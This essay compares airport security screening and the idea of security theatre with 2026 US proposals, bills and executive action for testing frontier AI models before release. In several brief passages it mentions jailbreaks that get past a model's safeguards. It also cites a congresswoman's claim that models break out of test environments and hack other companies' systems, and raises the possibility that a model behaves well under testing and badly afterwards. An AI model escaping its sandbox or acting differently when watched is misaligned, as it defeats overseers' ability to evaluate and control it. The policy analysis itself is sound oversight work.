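# Security screening for AI and the risk of security theatre

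## What security screening is and when it counts as theatre

Security screening means checking people, goods or systems before allowing them past a certain point. Airports screen passengers and bags before boarding, border officers screen travellers and freight, and AI companies and governments have begun to screen AI models before release. A screening regime is the set of rules, tests and legal powers behind such checks. For more than twenty years, critics of airport screening have called much of it security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel safer while doing little or nothing to reduce the risk. Some critics now expect AI testing to go the same way. Whether they are right depends on how much a given check reduces the risk, which is harder to determine than how strict the check looks.

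### From arrival to alarm

A security screen tests each thing that arrives and raises an alarm if the reading crosses a threshold. After an alarm, a person clears the case, searches further or stops it. At US airports, for instance, a body scanner checks passengers for weapons, explosives and other objects under their clothes. If the software flags something, an officer pats the passenger down and usually finds nothing of concern. In 2023, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens US air passengers, updated the software on its nearly 1,000 scanners and reported far fewer false alarms and fewer pat-downs as a result.

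Where to put the threshold is a choice, and it cuts both ways. A lower threshold catches more of the real threats and also sends more innocent people to be searched. A higher one shortens the queue and lets more through. An operator can therefore cut false alarms overnight without improving the test at all, simply by making the machine less sensitive, so a fall in false alarms is good news only if the screen still catches as much as before. (The TSA said that its update improved accuracy too.)

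Two rates measure how well a screen works. The detection rate is the share of real threats it catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. In 1987 airport screeners missed 20 per cent of the dangerous objects that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator of civil aviation, used in its tests. The FAA considered this detection rate of 80 per cent unsatisfactory. The 20 per cent figure comes from *Aviation Security*, 2001 testimony by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO added that screeners did markedly worse as the tests came closer to what a terrorist might try, so a detection rate means little without knowing what the testers hid and how.

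Neither rate measures how likely it is that a person who sets off the machine is dangerous. That also depends on the base rate, the share of real threats among everything screened. The American security technologist Bruce Schneier gives the example of a maternity ward where babies wore radio tags that set off an alarm at the door. His essay *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) puts infant abductions in the United States at about 233 over 22 years, against some four million births a year, or roughly one abduction for every 375,000 babies. At that rate, even a very good door alarm will go off mostly for nurses and parents who have taken a wrong turn. *All Security Involves Trade-offs*, a set of reader's notes on Schneier's book *Beyond Fear* (2003), records the general point that false alarms usually far outnumber missed attacks because attacks are rare, so a security system's failures fall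 mainly on innocent people.

The public pays for risk reduction, the fraction of expected harm that a measure removes by stopping or deterring attacks. This depends heavily on what happens away from the checkpoint. As Schneier observed in the book, a burglar alarm that sends the burglar to the house next door helps the owner but not the police, who have to protect the whole street. A screen can therefore have an excellent detection rate and remove very little risk. A screen that detects few attacks can also remove a lot of risk if even a modest chance of being caught deters attackers.

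An AI model can go through the same steps. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at its time. A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model before its release for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon or deceiving the people testing it. Evaluators score the results, and a threshold, which the developer has ideally fixed beforehand, separates acceptable results from alarming ones. The developer may then release the model, hold it back, or release it with safeguards, which are measures that stop a released model from giving dangerous help, such as refusals, filters and account suspensions. Filters are a second screen. Unlike an evaluation, which examines one model at length, a filter has to sort a constant stream of requests, nearly all of them harmless, which puts it in much the same position as the door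 alarm in the maternity ward.

### Feeling and reality

Schneier popularised the phrase "security theater" in *Beyond Fear*, where he applied it to countermeasures that "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality". His 2007 essay defines theatre by its purpose, as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure", whereas *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) describes measures that make people feel more secure without improving their security, which defines it by effect. A measure can meet one definition and not the other. A hospital may buy ankle tags purely to calm parents and still foil an abduction with them, and an agency that sincerely wants to stop bombs may buy a machine that cannot find any. Effect is the better test, because motives are hard to prove and good intentions don't make travellers safer. The test should also cover measures that improve security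 only a little, since almost any visible check will stop the occasional careless attacker.

The definition rests on the observation that feeling secure and being secure are separate, which gives four combinations. *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* (Schneier, 2008) has material on all four. A rabbit that sees a fox and bolts feels unsafe and is unsafe. A householder who has a working burglar alarm, and can tell from local crime figures that it works, feels safe and is safe. Someone who drives because they are afraid of flying feels unsafe in the air but would be safer there than on the road. Theatre produces the fourth combination, feeling safe without being safe, when the danger is real. Schneier's example from 2009 is the guard in an office lobby who looks at photo identity cards, although nobody has explained how knowing that a visitor owns such a card protects the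 building.

Security theatre changes how safe people feel without changing how safe they are. Schneier attacked it for years, but conceded in the 2007 essay that it is not always bad. If people are more frightened than the facts warrant, a measure that only soothes them makes their sense of the risk more accurate. The ankle tags are cheap and let parents relax while a doctor takes the baby away for tests. Tamper-resistant packaging on medicines, which appeared in the 1980s after some notorious poisonings, would not stop anyone with a syringe, but the risk was already minimal and the packaging persuaded people of that. Schneier even defended posting National Guard troops with unloaded guns in US airports after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He wrote that they made little sense as a defence but were probably the right way to reassure a nervous public that it was safe to fly.

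The concession covers only cases where fear exceeds danger and somebody knows that it does. Schneier still thought most theatre was a bad trade-off, and said that politicians and companies usually use it to avoid the hard work of making people safer. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, an account of a talk he gave on the subject, reports an objection from the audience that if the danger later grows, people will still feel safe and underestimate it. This is a more serious concern for AI than it was for airports in 2002, because AI's abilities change from year to year, and reassurance that was harmless for one model may be badly wrong for its successor. By 2009 Schneier was less keen on the idea. He wrote that the public needed direct appeals to its feelings, with leaders who behaved calmly, and listed the same National Guard troops as a clear example of theatre.

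### The agency behind the phrase

Schneier has said that he coined the term "security theatre" specifically to describe the TSA. Before 2001, airlines were responsible for screening their passengers and hired private firms to do it under FAA rules. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2000), published fifteen months before the September 11 attacks, found that annual turnover among screeners at large airports often exceeded 100 per cent and had recently reached 400 per cent in at least one case. Many screeners earned the minimum wage or close to it and could earn more at the airport's fast-food restaurants. In the foreign countries that GAO examined, screeners were paid more and turnover was about half as high.

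Congress responded to the attacks by making screening a federal job. President George W. Bush signed the act that created the TSA on 19 November 2001, and the agency had taken over security operations by the end of 2002. In March 2003 it moved into the new Department of Homeland Security, according to the TSA's fact sheet.

Airport screening by the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is now a very large operation. In *Oversight Hearing*, McNeill (2026), then the agency's acting head, told a House subcommittee that it screened 906.7 million passengers, 2.1 billion pieces of hand luggage and 480 million hold bags at more than 430 airports in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *TSA proposes over 8,000 job cuts to Congress in new budget* (2026) put the workforce at about 65,000. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) put the administration's request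 for fiscal year 2027 at $11.49 billion, about 3 per cent above the 2025 level. Testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gave a total of $11.7 billion, or $6.1 billion after subtracting fees and other collections.

The same request would shrink the agency to 53,199 positions. More than 4,500 positions would be cut because private contractors would take over screening at all airports in the TSA's two smallest size classes. This would partly restore the arrangement that Congress abandoned in 2001, though such contractors now follow the TSA's procedures.

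Experts still disagree about whether all this amounts to theatre. In *An ode to America's most useless federal agency*, a *Newsweek* article for the agency's twenty-fifth anniversary, Rahmanan (2026) asked Schneier and Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation in Denver and lead author of a textbook on aviation security. Schneier said that the improvements that mattered were reinforced cockpit doors and passengers who know to fight back, and that "so much of everything else is security theater." Price disagreed, saying that passengers may not realise a hijacking is under way and that the next attackers may bring guns or explosives instead of the knives used in 2001. He does not consider screening theatre, but he said that a little theatre has benefits if there is a robust system behind it, and he believes there is.

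Schneier and Price disagree less than they seem to. Schneier prefers federal screeners to poorly paid contractors, but he objects to much of what the screeners have to do, such as confiscating small blades, limiting liquids and checking photo identity cards. Price defends the system as a whole. Both could be right, because a sound system can contain useless rules, and the TSA has admitted to at least one. *Everything We Know About Security Is Wrong* (2007) recounts that in 2007 Kip Hawley, then the TSA's chief, lifted a two-year ban on cigarette lighters and called the confiscations security theatre, because a terrorist could set off a bomb just as well with a small battery. It makes more sense to ask whether each measure is theatre than whether the agency is.

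The weak point in Price's case is his condition that there be a robust system behind the curtain. The most direct way to check for one is with covert tests, in which investigators pose as attackers without warning the screeners, and Price himself wants more recent testing. The TSA instead gave *Newsweek* examples of what its officers had found, including a knife in a toothpaste tube and a smoke grenade in a jar of peanut butter. These finds show that officers catch some things, but they don't show how much gets past or whether anyone meant to use the knife.

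### Three things that are not theatre

Security theatre fails to reduce risk, though people often use the word "theatre" for measures that are not worth the money. *Beyond Fear* separates the two complaints. The Berkman Klein Center's *Beyond Fear* page reproduces the five questions that Schneier would ask of any measure: what it protects, what the risks are, how well it reduces them, what new risks it creates, and how much money, convenience or freedom people must give up for it. An extravagant measure may reduce risk very well but require people to give up too much. Grounding every aircraft would end hijacking, for example, and a clothes shop could cut theft by removing its fitting rooms, where most shoplifting takes place, but it would lose more in sales than it saved in stock. A government that scraps a piece of theatre loses only some reassurance, but if it scraps a measure that works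 but is not worth the money, some of the risk returns and somebody has to decide how much of it to accept.

A measure that works only by deterrence is easy to mistake for theatre because it may never catch anyone. Price's favourite evidence is an example of deterrence. In January 1973 the US government made the screening of all passengers and baggage compulsory, and hijackings of American carriers fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973. Rahmanan points out that screening was not the only cause, but a drop that steep is hard to reconcile with the idea that screening did nothing. A count of arrests would have missed most of the hijackers it deterred.

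Deterrence, like security theatre, depends on how a measure looks. A sign saying that an alarm protects the house may turn a burglar away even if there is no alarm, and the soldiers with empty guns may have discouraged somebody who did not know the guns were empty. Any such effect reduces the risk, whatever the measure was meant to do. But according to Schneier, visible alarms work better against opportunists than against attackers who have picked a target and studied it. Airports and the evaluators of AI models have most reason to fear the second kind of attacker.

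The effect of some measures is unknown. Schneier wrote in 2008 that people can soon judge a new burglar alarm from crime figures, but they cannot judge a national counterterrorism system that way if there were no attacks before or after it was introduced. The book makes the same point about a house that has never had a break-in, which may have defeated many burglars or may never have attracted one. Tests of whether AI models can help with a particular kind of attack have this problem for as long as that attack has not happened. Critics who call such a measure theatre and agencies that call it effective are both claiming knowledge they do not have, while the burdens of the measure are certain. Rahmanan concludes that after a quarter of a century the TSA should be able to say which of its rules prevent attacks, and has little business insisting on them if it cannot. That seems fair for rules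 old enough to have been tested, but rather harsh for new ones.

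## Proposals to screen AI as aviation is screened

Aviation has two screening systems, and a call to screen AI the way aviation does could mean either. Before airlines may carry passengers in an aircraft, its maker must show the FAA, through analysis and ground and flight tests, that the design meets published standards. The FAA then issues a type certificate. Each aircraft built to the design also needs its own certificate, but the maker only has to show that it matches the approved design and is fit to fly. If a fault is discovered later, the FAA can order repairs or ground every aircraft of the type. The TSA screens people, comparing each passenger's name with government watchlists before the flight and scanning the passenger at the airport. It repeats both checks on every trip, however often the person has flown before.

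FAA certification deals mostly with accidents. Engineers look for ways a machine could break or a pilot could make a mistake, and inspection doesn't change how a crack spreads in a wing. The TSA deals with people who mean harm and can change their plans once they learn what officers look for. AI poses both kinds of danger, so a proposal that borrows from only one agency misses part of the danger.

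### The model, the customer and the request

An AI company can screen at three points. It can test the model before release, like type certification for an aircraft. It can check customers by asking applicants who they are and reserving the most capable versions for people it has reason to trust, much as the TSA gives lighter screening to travellers it has vetted beforehand. It can also check each request by filtering what users type and what the model answers, like X-raying bags at an airport.

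Suppose a model knows enough virology to help a novice grow a dangerous virus. A test before release can reveal this, but vaccine researchers may need the same knowledge, so the developer still has to decide whether to withhold it from everybody or give it only to laboratories it has vetted. Even with vetted laboratories, somebody could steal a researcher's password, so it would be wise to check requests as well. The public would therefore learn rather little about the danger from a certificate for the model alone. Whoever issues the certificate also has to find out how the developer will check customers and requests, and whether those checks work.

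Most of the proposals that have drawn attention in Washington focus on the AI model. Their backers cite the FAA, the FDA, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers, rather than the TSA. None of these proposals makes government screening of every user or request a main provision. They leave those checks to the companies. Airlines were similarly responsible for screening passengers at American airports before 2001, but the FAA set rules for their screeners and tested them.

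In June 2026 the government imposed a blunt restriction on customers, barring foreign nationals from using the best models of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic temporarily disabled two models altogether, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

### Two companies disagree about the veto

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published its plan for a federal system to evaluate frontier AI models. Khan (2026) reviews the plan clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to submit it to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The plan covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and "recursive self-improvement",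 meaning AI that speeds up the development of better AI. But CAISI could not stop a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without the result.

Khan concludes that the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. CAISI currently has very few resources. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) puts its budget at $15 million, roughly what the TSA spends in half a day. CAISI could easily fail to test a model before the deadline, in which case the company would only have had to wait.

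A test can be more than theatre even if failing it doesn't block a model's release. If a bad result exposes the developer to lawsuits or drives away customers, the developer has a reason to fix the model before releasing it. OpenAI's plan includes liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption for companies that follow the rules. But Khan points out that the plan covers liability in a single sentence of principle and never defines "severe risk", the term on which the evaluations, the liability and the whistleblower protections all depend. Such definitions can remain unsettled for years after a law is passed. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the government still had not settled on a definition of the incidents companies must report.

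In 2023 OpenAI had gone further and openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A licensing system would normally let a regulator refuse a licence. OpenAI has since moved part of the way back towards that position. In September 2026 it endorsed a measure that would require companies to submit their technology to outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

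Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gave the opposite answer on the veto eight days after OpenAI's plan came out. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, takes the FAA as his model. Any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo tests in four areas:

- cybersecurity
- biological weapons
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research and development that could speed up the other three dangers

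The testers could work for a government agency like the FAA or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If they found unacceptable risks, the government could block the release, or reverse it if the model was already out. Amodei would limit this power to the four areas and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Companies would also have to guard their models against theft and report safety incidents promptly.

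This was a change of position. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a law written then might have created pointless paperwork while missing the main risks. Anthropic therefore backed laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results. By mid-2026 its Mythos Preview model had shown that AI could threaten the security of banks and infrastructure, and Amodei judged that disclosure was no longer enough.

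His earlier worry still applies. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. Khan was writing about OpenAI's plan, but two of Amodei's four areas are much the same as these. An FAA engineer who refuses a certificate can name the published standard the aircraft failed to meet, but an AI examiner with a veto and no agreed measure would have to use judgement. A developer that passed could then advertise a certificate whose meaning nobody could state exactly.

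That week's events gave both companies an argument. Two days after Anthropic published its plan, the government issued the order against its models. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and had told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety tests. According to Sexton, the order did not follow from any systematic evaluation. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the models safe. People who distrust a veto can cite this as an example of how officials might use one. But the government blocked the models without an FAA-style law, so leaving a veto out of a new law would not necessarily prevent a repeat. On balance, the episode supports Amodei's version, in which the law sets out who may stop a model and on what grounds.

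### Drugs, reactors and stockbrokers

Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Donald Trump, has compared vetting AI models to approving drugs. Drug approval puts the burden of proof on the maker, who has to run trials to show that the product is safe and effective, while the regulator can wait until the evidence is good enough. This appeals to people who think AI companies should bear the same burden, but drug approval is slow. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the process in the United States or Europe, whereas AI companies release new frontier models within months of each other.

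Even with a much faster process, there would be a problem with what the approval covers. The US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug for a stated condition, at a stated dose, on the strength of trials in patients who have that condition. A general-purpose model has no stated condition. The same system writes tax letters, debugs software and answers questions about pathogens, and its makers learn of many uses only after customers have thought of them. (Doctors can also prescribe drugs for conditions that the regulator never considered, but at least there is a doctor in between.)

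Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, takes the nuclear regulator as his model instead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each power station, keeps inspectors on site and can order a shutdown. The reactor is a clearly better comparison than the airliner in one respect, because it can endanger people nearby before it has sold any electricity, and an AI model may likewise do damage while it is still inside the company. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, says this has already happened, complaining in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A check just before public release would come too late to prevent that.

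Amodei also thinks AI may come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, perhaps fairly soon, and that it would then need stricter rules than the ones he proposes. He prefers to wait, for the same reason he gives for not backing binding rules in 2024. Whether waiting is sensible depends on how much warning there will be. As he stresses in his essay, legislation takes years while AI capabilities change in months, so if legislators wait until the danger is obvious, the law might well come too late.

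In July 2026, two further plans took their model from finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a non-governmental body that oversees American brokerage firms. The firms fund it, and it gets its authority from a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI, in which a board of independent technical experts would review models. According to Claims Journal, the industry would fund the body so that it could afford good staff and enough computing power, and the body would develop its tests for cyber and biological dangers with government agencies and national laboratories. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the idea.

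Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped draw up a similar plan within the administration for an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Officials were still discussing the plan that month and had not settled what tests the regulator would use or who would pay for it. The president had not yet seen the plan.

The FINRA comparison is mostly about who runs and pays for the screening, and much less about what the screening looks for. FINRA examines firms and registers the people who work for them, but it does not approve each product in advance as the FAA approves aircraft. A similar body could hire faster and pay more than a government department, which matters when the best evaluators can earn a great deal at the companies they would be evaluating. But those companies would be funding their own examiner. Airlines also paid for passenger screening before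 2001, and they spent little on it. Federal oversight would have to compensate for this, and Bessent's plan did not yet specify how.

### The bills in Congress

Proposals for compulsory tests have been before Congress since 2025, when Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the bill's proposed testing programme, which would sit inside the Department of Energy and be compulsory for any developer whose systems cross a threshold of computing power. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also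 have overridden state AI laws.

Sexton makes the plainest case for screening models before release. Before each launch, somebody should have to decide whether the model is safe, and the developer should not be allowed to release it if it isn't. CAISI could do this. It sits in the same department as the office that runs export controls, and it could get classified intelligence more easily than a private firm could. But agencies can be slow, and a president could pressure CAISI for reasons unrelated to safety.

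Sexton's alternative is for the government to license private auditors, which the bills call independent verification organisations. Private auditors might work faster and be harder for the White House to pressure. But the companies they audit would pay them, and they could end up approving systems without proper scrutiny. Sexton doesn't choose between the two options, but insists that either would require a much larger budget for CAISI, of at least $100 million a year.

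The proposal for private auditors comes from a long draft called the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. In July the two representatives introduced its core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. That bill would have overridden fewer state laws, but it would still have overridden new ones on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients.

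Under the July bill, an auditor that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model, even during development. Sexton pointed out that the bill did not require anyone, public or private, to decide beforehand whether a model should be released. A similar aviation law would let the FAA ground aircraft without requiring it to certify them first.

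By the first week of December 2026 there were three serious bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, without Obernolte's name on it, with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a marked change from the summer drafts.

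| Proposal | What it screens, and when | Who tests | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan, June 2026 | Frontier models, before release | CAISI, plus yearly private audits of the company | Nobody; the developer may release once the deadline passes |
| Amodei's plan, June 2026 | Models above a computing threshold, in four risk areas | A government agency or authorised private testers | The government, which can also reverse a release |
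| Bessent's plan, July 2026 | Top AI models; tests undecided | An independent regulator under the Securities and Exchange Commission | Undecided |
| Sexton's plan, August 2026 | Models above a threshold of training volume and capability, before release and afterwards | CAISI or licensed private auditors | A failed review blocks release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Advanced models, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | The government, if a model is dangerous |
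| MONITOR Act | Advanced models, before release | Independent verification organisations | The government; no release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Frontier models, before internal use as well as before release | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |

The MONITOR Act is the closest to aviation's type certificate, because a developer would need approval before every release of an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block models but would set no binding standard for judging them, so critics could object that a company cannot know in advance what it must do to pass.

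Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it also departs furthest from how aviation is regulated. It would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, so it covers some harms that occur after release. It would also let CAISI require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The FAA has no comparable power to limit how fast Boeing improves its aircraft. The bill's sponsors evidently regard the pace of development as dangerous in itself.

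The bill's weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues reasonably call that a very long wait given the speed of AI. Several generations of models could come and go in that time, with only the emergency powers to cover them. But a shorter delay would also be risky, because the government has yet to write many of the tests. Khan makes a related point about OpenAI's plan, which would also override state laws. If Congress cancelled those laws before the federal tests existed, neither would be in force for a time. The December bills avoid that gap by leaving the stronger state laws alone.

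### How far the aviation analogy holds

The comparison with the FAA is apt in several ways. A badly designed airliner can kill people who had no part in designing it, and a badly designed AI model might too, which is a good reason not to leave the maker as the sole judge of its safety. Both industries also have few makers. Khan counts roughly five frontier AI companies and suggests that, with so few, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private auditors. Finally, the FAA can ground an aircraft it has already approved. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for twenty months from March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people.

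The analogy is weaker on measurement. For the worst kinds of failure in a large airliner, FAA guidance sets a target of less than about one per billion flight hours. Test flights could not demonstrate this, because a fleet would need to fly some three billion hours without such a failure to establish it with 95 per cent confidence. Engineers instead calculate the rate from how often the parts fail. If each of two independent hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This works because engineers know the parts' failure rates and can keep the systems separate.

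No one can calculate a failure rate this way for a language model, because its abilities come from training rather than from components with known failure rates. Its layers of protection are also hard to keep independent, since one cleverly worded request may get past both the model's refusals and the filter behind them. Every copy of the model is identical, so a trick that works on one works on millions. An evaluator can report that a model gave no dangerous help in a certain number of attempts, but this is much weaker evidence than a calculated failure rate.

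Aircraft designs are also fairly stable. A type certificate covers a particular design, and significant changes to it need fresh approval. Even this process can miss a dangerous change. On the 737 MAX, Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor, and the FAA certified the aircraft without grasping the danger. AI developers change their products far more often. They retrain models, adjust filters and connect models to new tools, while customers build products on top that the developer never tested. A law that certifies models would have to specify which of these changes require a new test. Examiners could not keep up if every change required one, but testing only new models would allow a product to change a great deal under an old certificate.

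An aircraft's uses are limited too. Its manual sets out how heavy it may be, how fast it may fly and in what conditions, and only a licensed pilot may fly it. Regulators certify the aircraft on the assumption that these limits hold. A frontier model is often available to anyone with an email address, for purposes that nobody can list beforehand. The closest match for aviation safety as a whole would therefore be a certificate for the model combined with some check on its users, at least for the most dangerous abilities. Sexton's plan partly does this by releasing models in stages, starting with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure.

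The biggest gap in the comparison with aircraft certification concerns attackers. Two of the four risks on Amodei's list, cyberattacks and biological weapons, come largely from people who set out to misuse a model and who study its safeguards. A model that passed its tests may become much less safe overnight if somebody publishes a new jailbreak, even though the model hasn't changed, whereas an aircraft is about as safe the day after its tests as it was during them. The TSA, with all its troubles, is therefore the better comparison for these risks. Loss of control looks more like the kind of problem the FAA handles, except that a model, unlike an aircraft part, may be able to behave well during testing and badly afterwards.

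Computing power is an uncertain trigger for much the same reason. It does let a developer know before training starts whether the rules will apply. But it measures how much effort went into a model, not how dangerous it is, and more efficient methods keep producing models that would once have needed far more computing power. A threshold fixed by statute would probably miss a growing number of dangerous models over time. Sexton's plan, which is based on capability as well as training volume, should work better over time, although somebody has to measure a model's capability before knowing whether the law applies.

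### A gate and what comes after it

A single verdict before release may seem unsuited to a model whose uses and attackers keep changing. In May 2026, *Fortune* published a rival proposal for continuous safety management, which aviation also uses. Since 2015, FAA rules have required scheduled airlines to run safety management systems, under which they look for hazards in daily operations, assess them, change their procedures and check whether the changes worked. An AI company doing the same would watch for misuse, investigate near misses, retest its models after each change and tighten its safeguards as new methods of attack appeared.

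Continuous management suits AI in ways that certification does not. It doesn't need a complete list of uses, because the company learns about them as they arise, and it doesn't assume that earlier test results still hold. It might also lead to better tests, since examiners would find out what had actually gone wrong. The objection is that it relies on learning from incidents, and some incidents would be too catastrophic to allow even once. An airline can collect thousands of reports of minor mishaps and spot a pattern before anyone dies, but there may be no minor incidents before a model helps somebody start a pandemic. Continuous management also relies on the company to notice and report problems, even when a report would delay a profitable product.

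Several people who want AI models screened before release also want them monitored afterwards. Sexton writes that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact", and would have oversight run throughout development and continue after release, with every decision to block or release a model limited in time and as reversible as possible. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would require developers to test for dangerous capabilities before public release, add safeguards if they find any, and keep evaluating afterwards. Amodei's plan includes incident reports and the power to reverse a release. Aviation itself combines certification with constant monitoring, so proposals to monitor AI instead of certifying it adopt only half of the aviation system.

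How much a regulator must rely on testing before release depends on how the developer releases the model. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can see the requests, cut off a customer, repair a filter or withdraw the model, so an examiner who is unsure could reasonably allow a limited release and watch what happens. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards, and no regulator can recall those copies. The test before release is then almost the only check on the model, and an examiner ought to demand much stronger evidence before approving it.

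## Government reviews of AI models now in operation

The federal government already reviews frontier models before release, while Congress is still debating these bills. CAISI tests models under agreements with developers. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 added a second review, led by the security agencies and the Treasury. Both reviews are officially voluntary. But ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market, which gave every developer reason to wonder what would happen if it declined to take part.

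### CAISI and the TRAINS taskforce

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave its staff access to major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 it also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (AI Law Wiki, 2026). Developers supply their models, and CAISI tests them for abilities relevant to national security and reports the results to the developers. CAISI has no legal power to delay a release, so its findings are only advisory.

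Advice can be enough when a problem is quick to fix. In 2025 CAISI's testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Together they could have let an attacker take over the session, and OpenAI reported that it fixed them within one business day. The arrangement would face a much harder test if a finding called for months of retraining while a rival was about to launch.

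Some tests require knowledge that a civilian office does not have. For example, an evaluator needs classified information to judge whether a model's answer would help somebody build a nuclear weapon. In November 2024 the institute therefore set up an interagency group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), with specialists from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. The government has published little about what the group has tested or found.

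CAISI used to publish some of its work. Its September 2025 report on the Chinese company DeepSeek found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, against 8 per cent for the American models tested. Other researchers could try to repeat a published result like this. In June, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised CAISI for doing such work in public. That month, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites a *Wall Street Journal* report based on unnamed sources.

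### The path through Executive Order 14409

The Next Web reports that an earlier draft of the order required a 90-day review before release, and that Trump rejected it on 21 May because he feared it might weaken America's lead in AI. The version he signed, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to take part and gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days.

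The government first decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Agencies had 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it. The director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and others. A developer can ask for a ruling while its model is still in development.

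The benchmark's tasks, scoring and threshold are secret, but it is known to measure cyber capability, which usually means skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. That is only one of the four dangers on Amodei's list. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would apparently fall outside the order's definition. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements, although the order doesn't mention CAISI or TRAINS by name. It mentions CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, only as a channel for consulting the Commerce Secretary.

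Officials then wrote a framework to put the order into practice, and people they briefed have described parts of it to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026) describes a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, with no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It is unclear how this description fits with the benchmark. Perhaps a model counts as a national security risk if it scores above the threshold, in which case the vagueness matters less than it seems to.

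The framework excludes open models, whose weights are published. This is odd on safety grounds, because testing before release matters most for these models, but it does limit the burden on smaller developers. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller and open-source labs still fear customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Customers would then be treating the review as a seal of quality even though its standards are unknown.

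Once the NSA has designated a model, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Press reports generally describe this period as 30 days before release, but the order sets no length for the stage in which only the partners have the model, so the public could wait well over a month.

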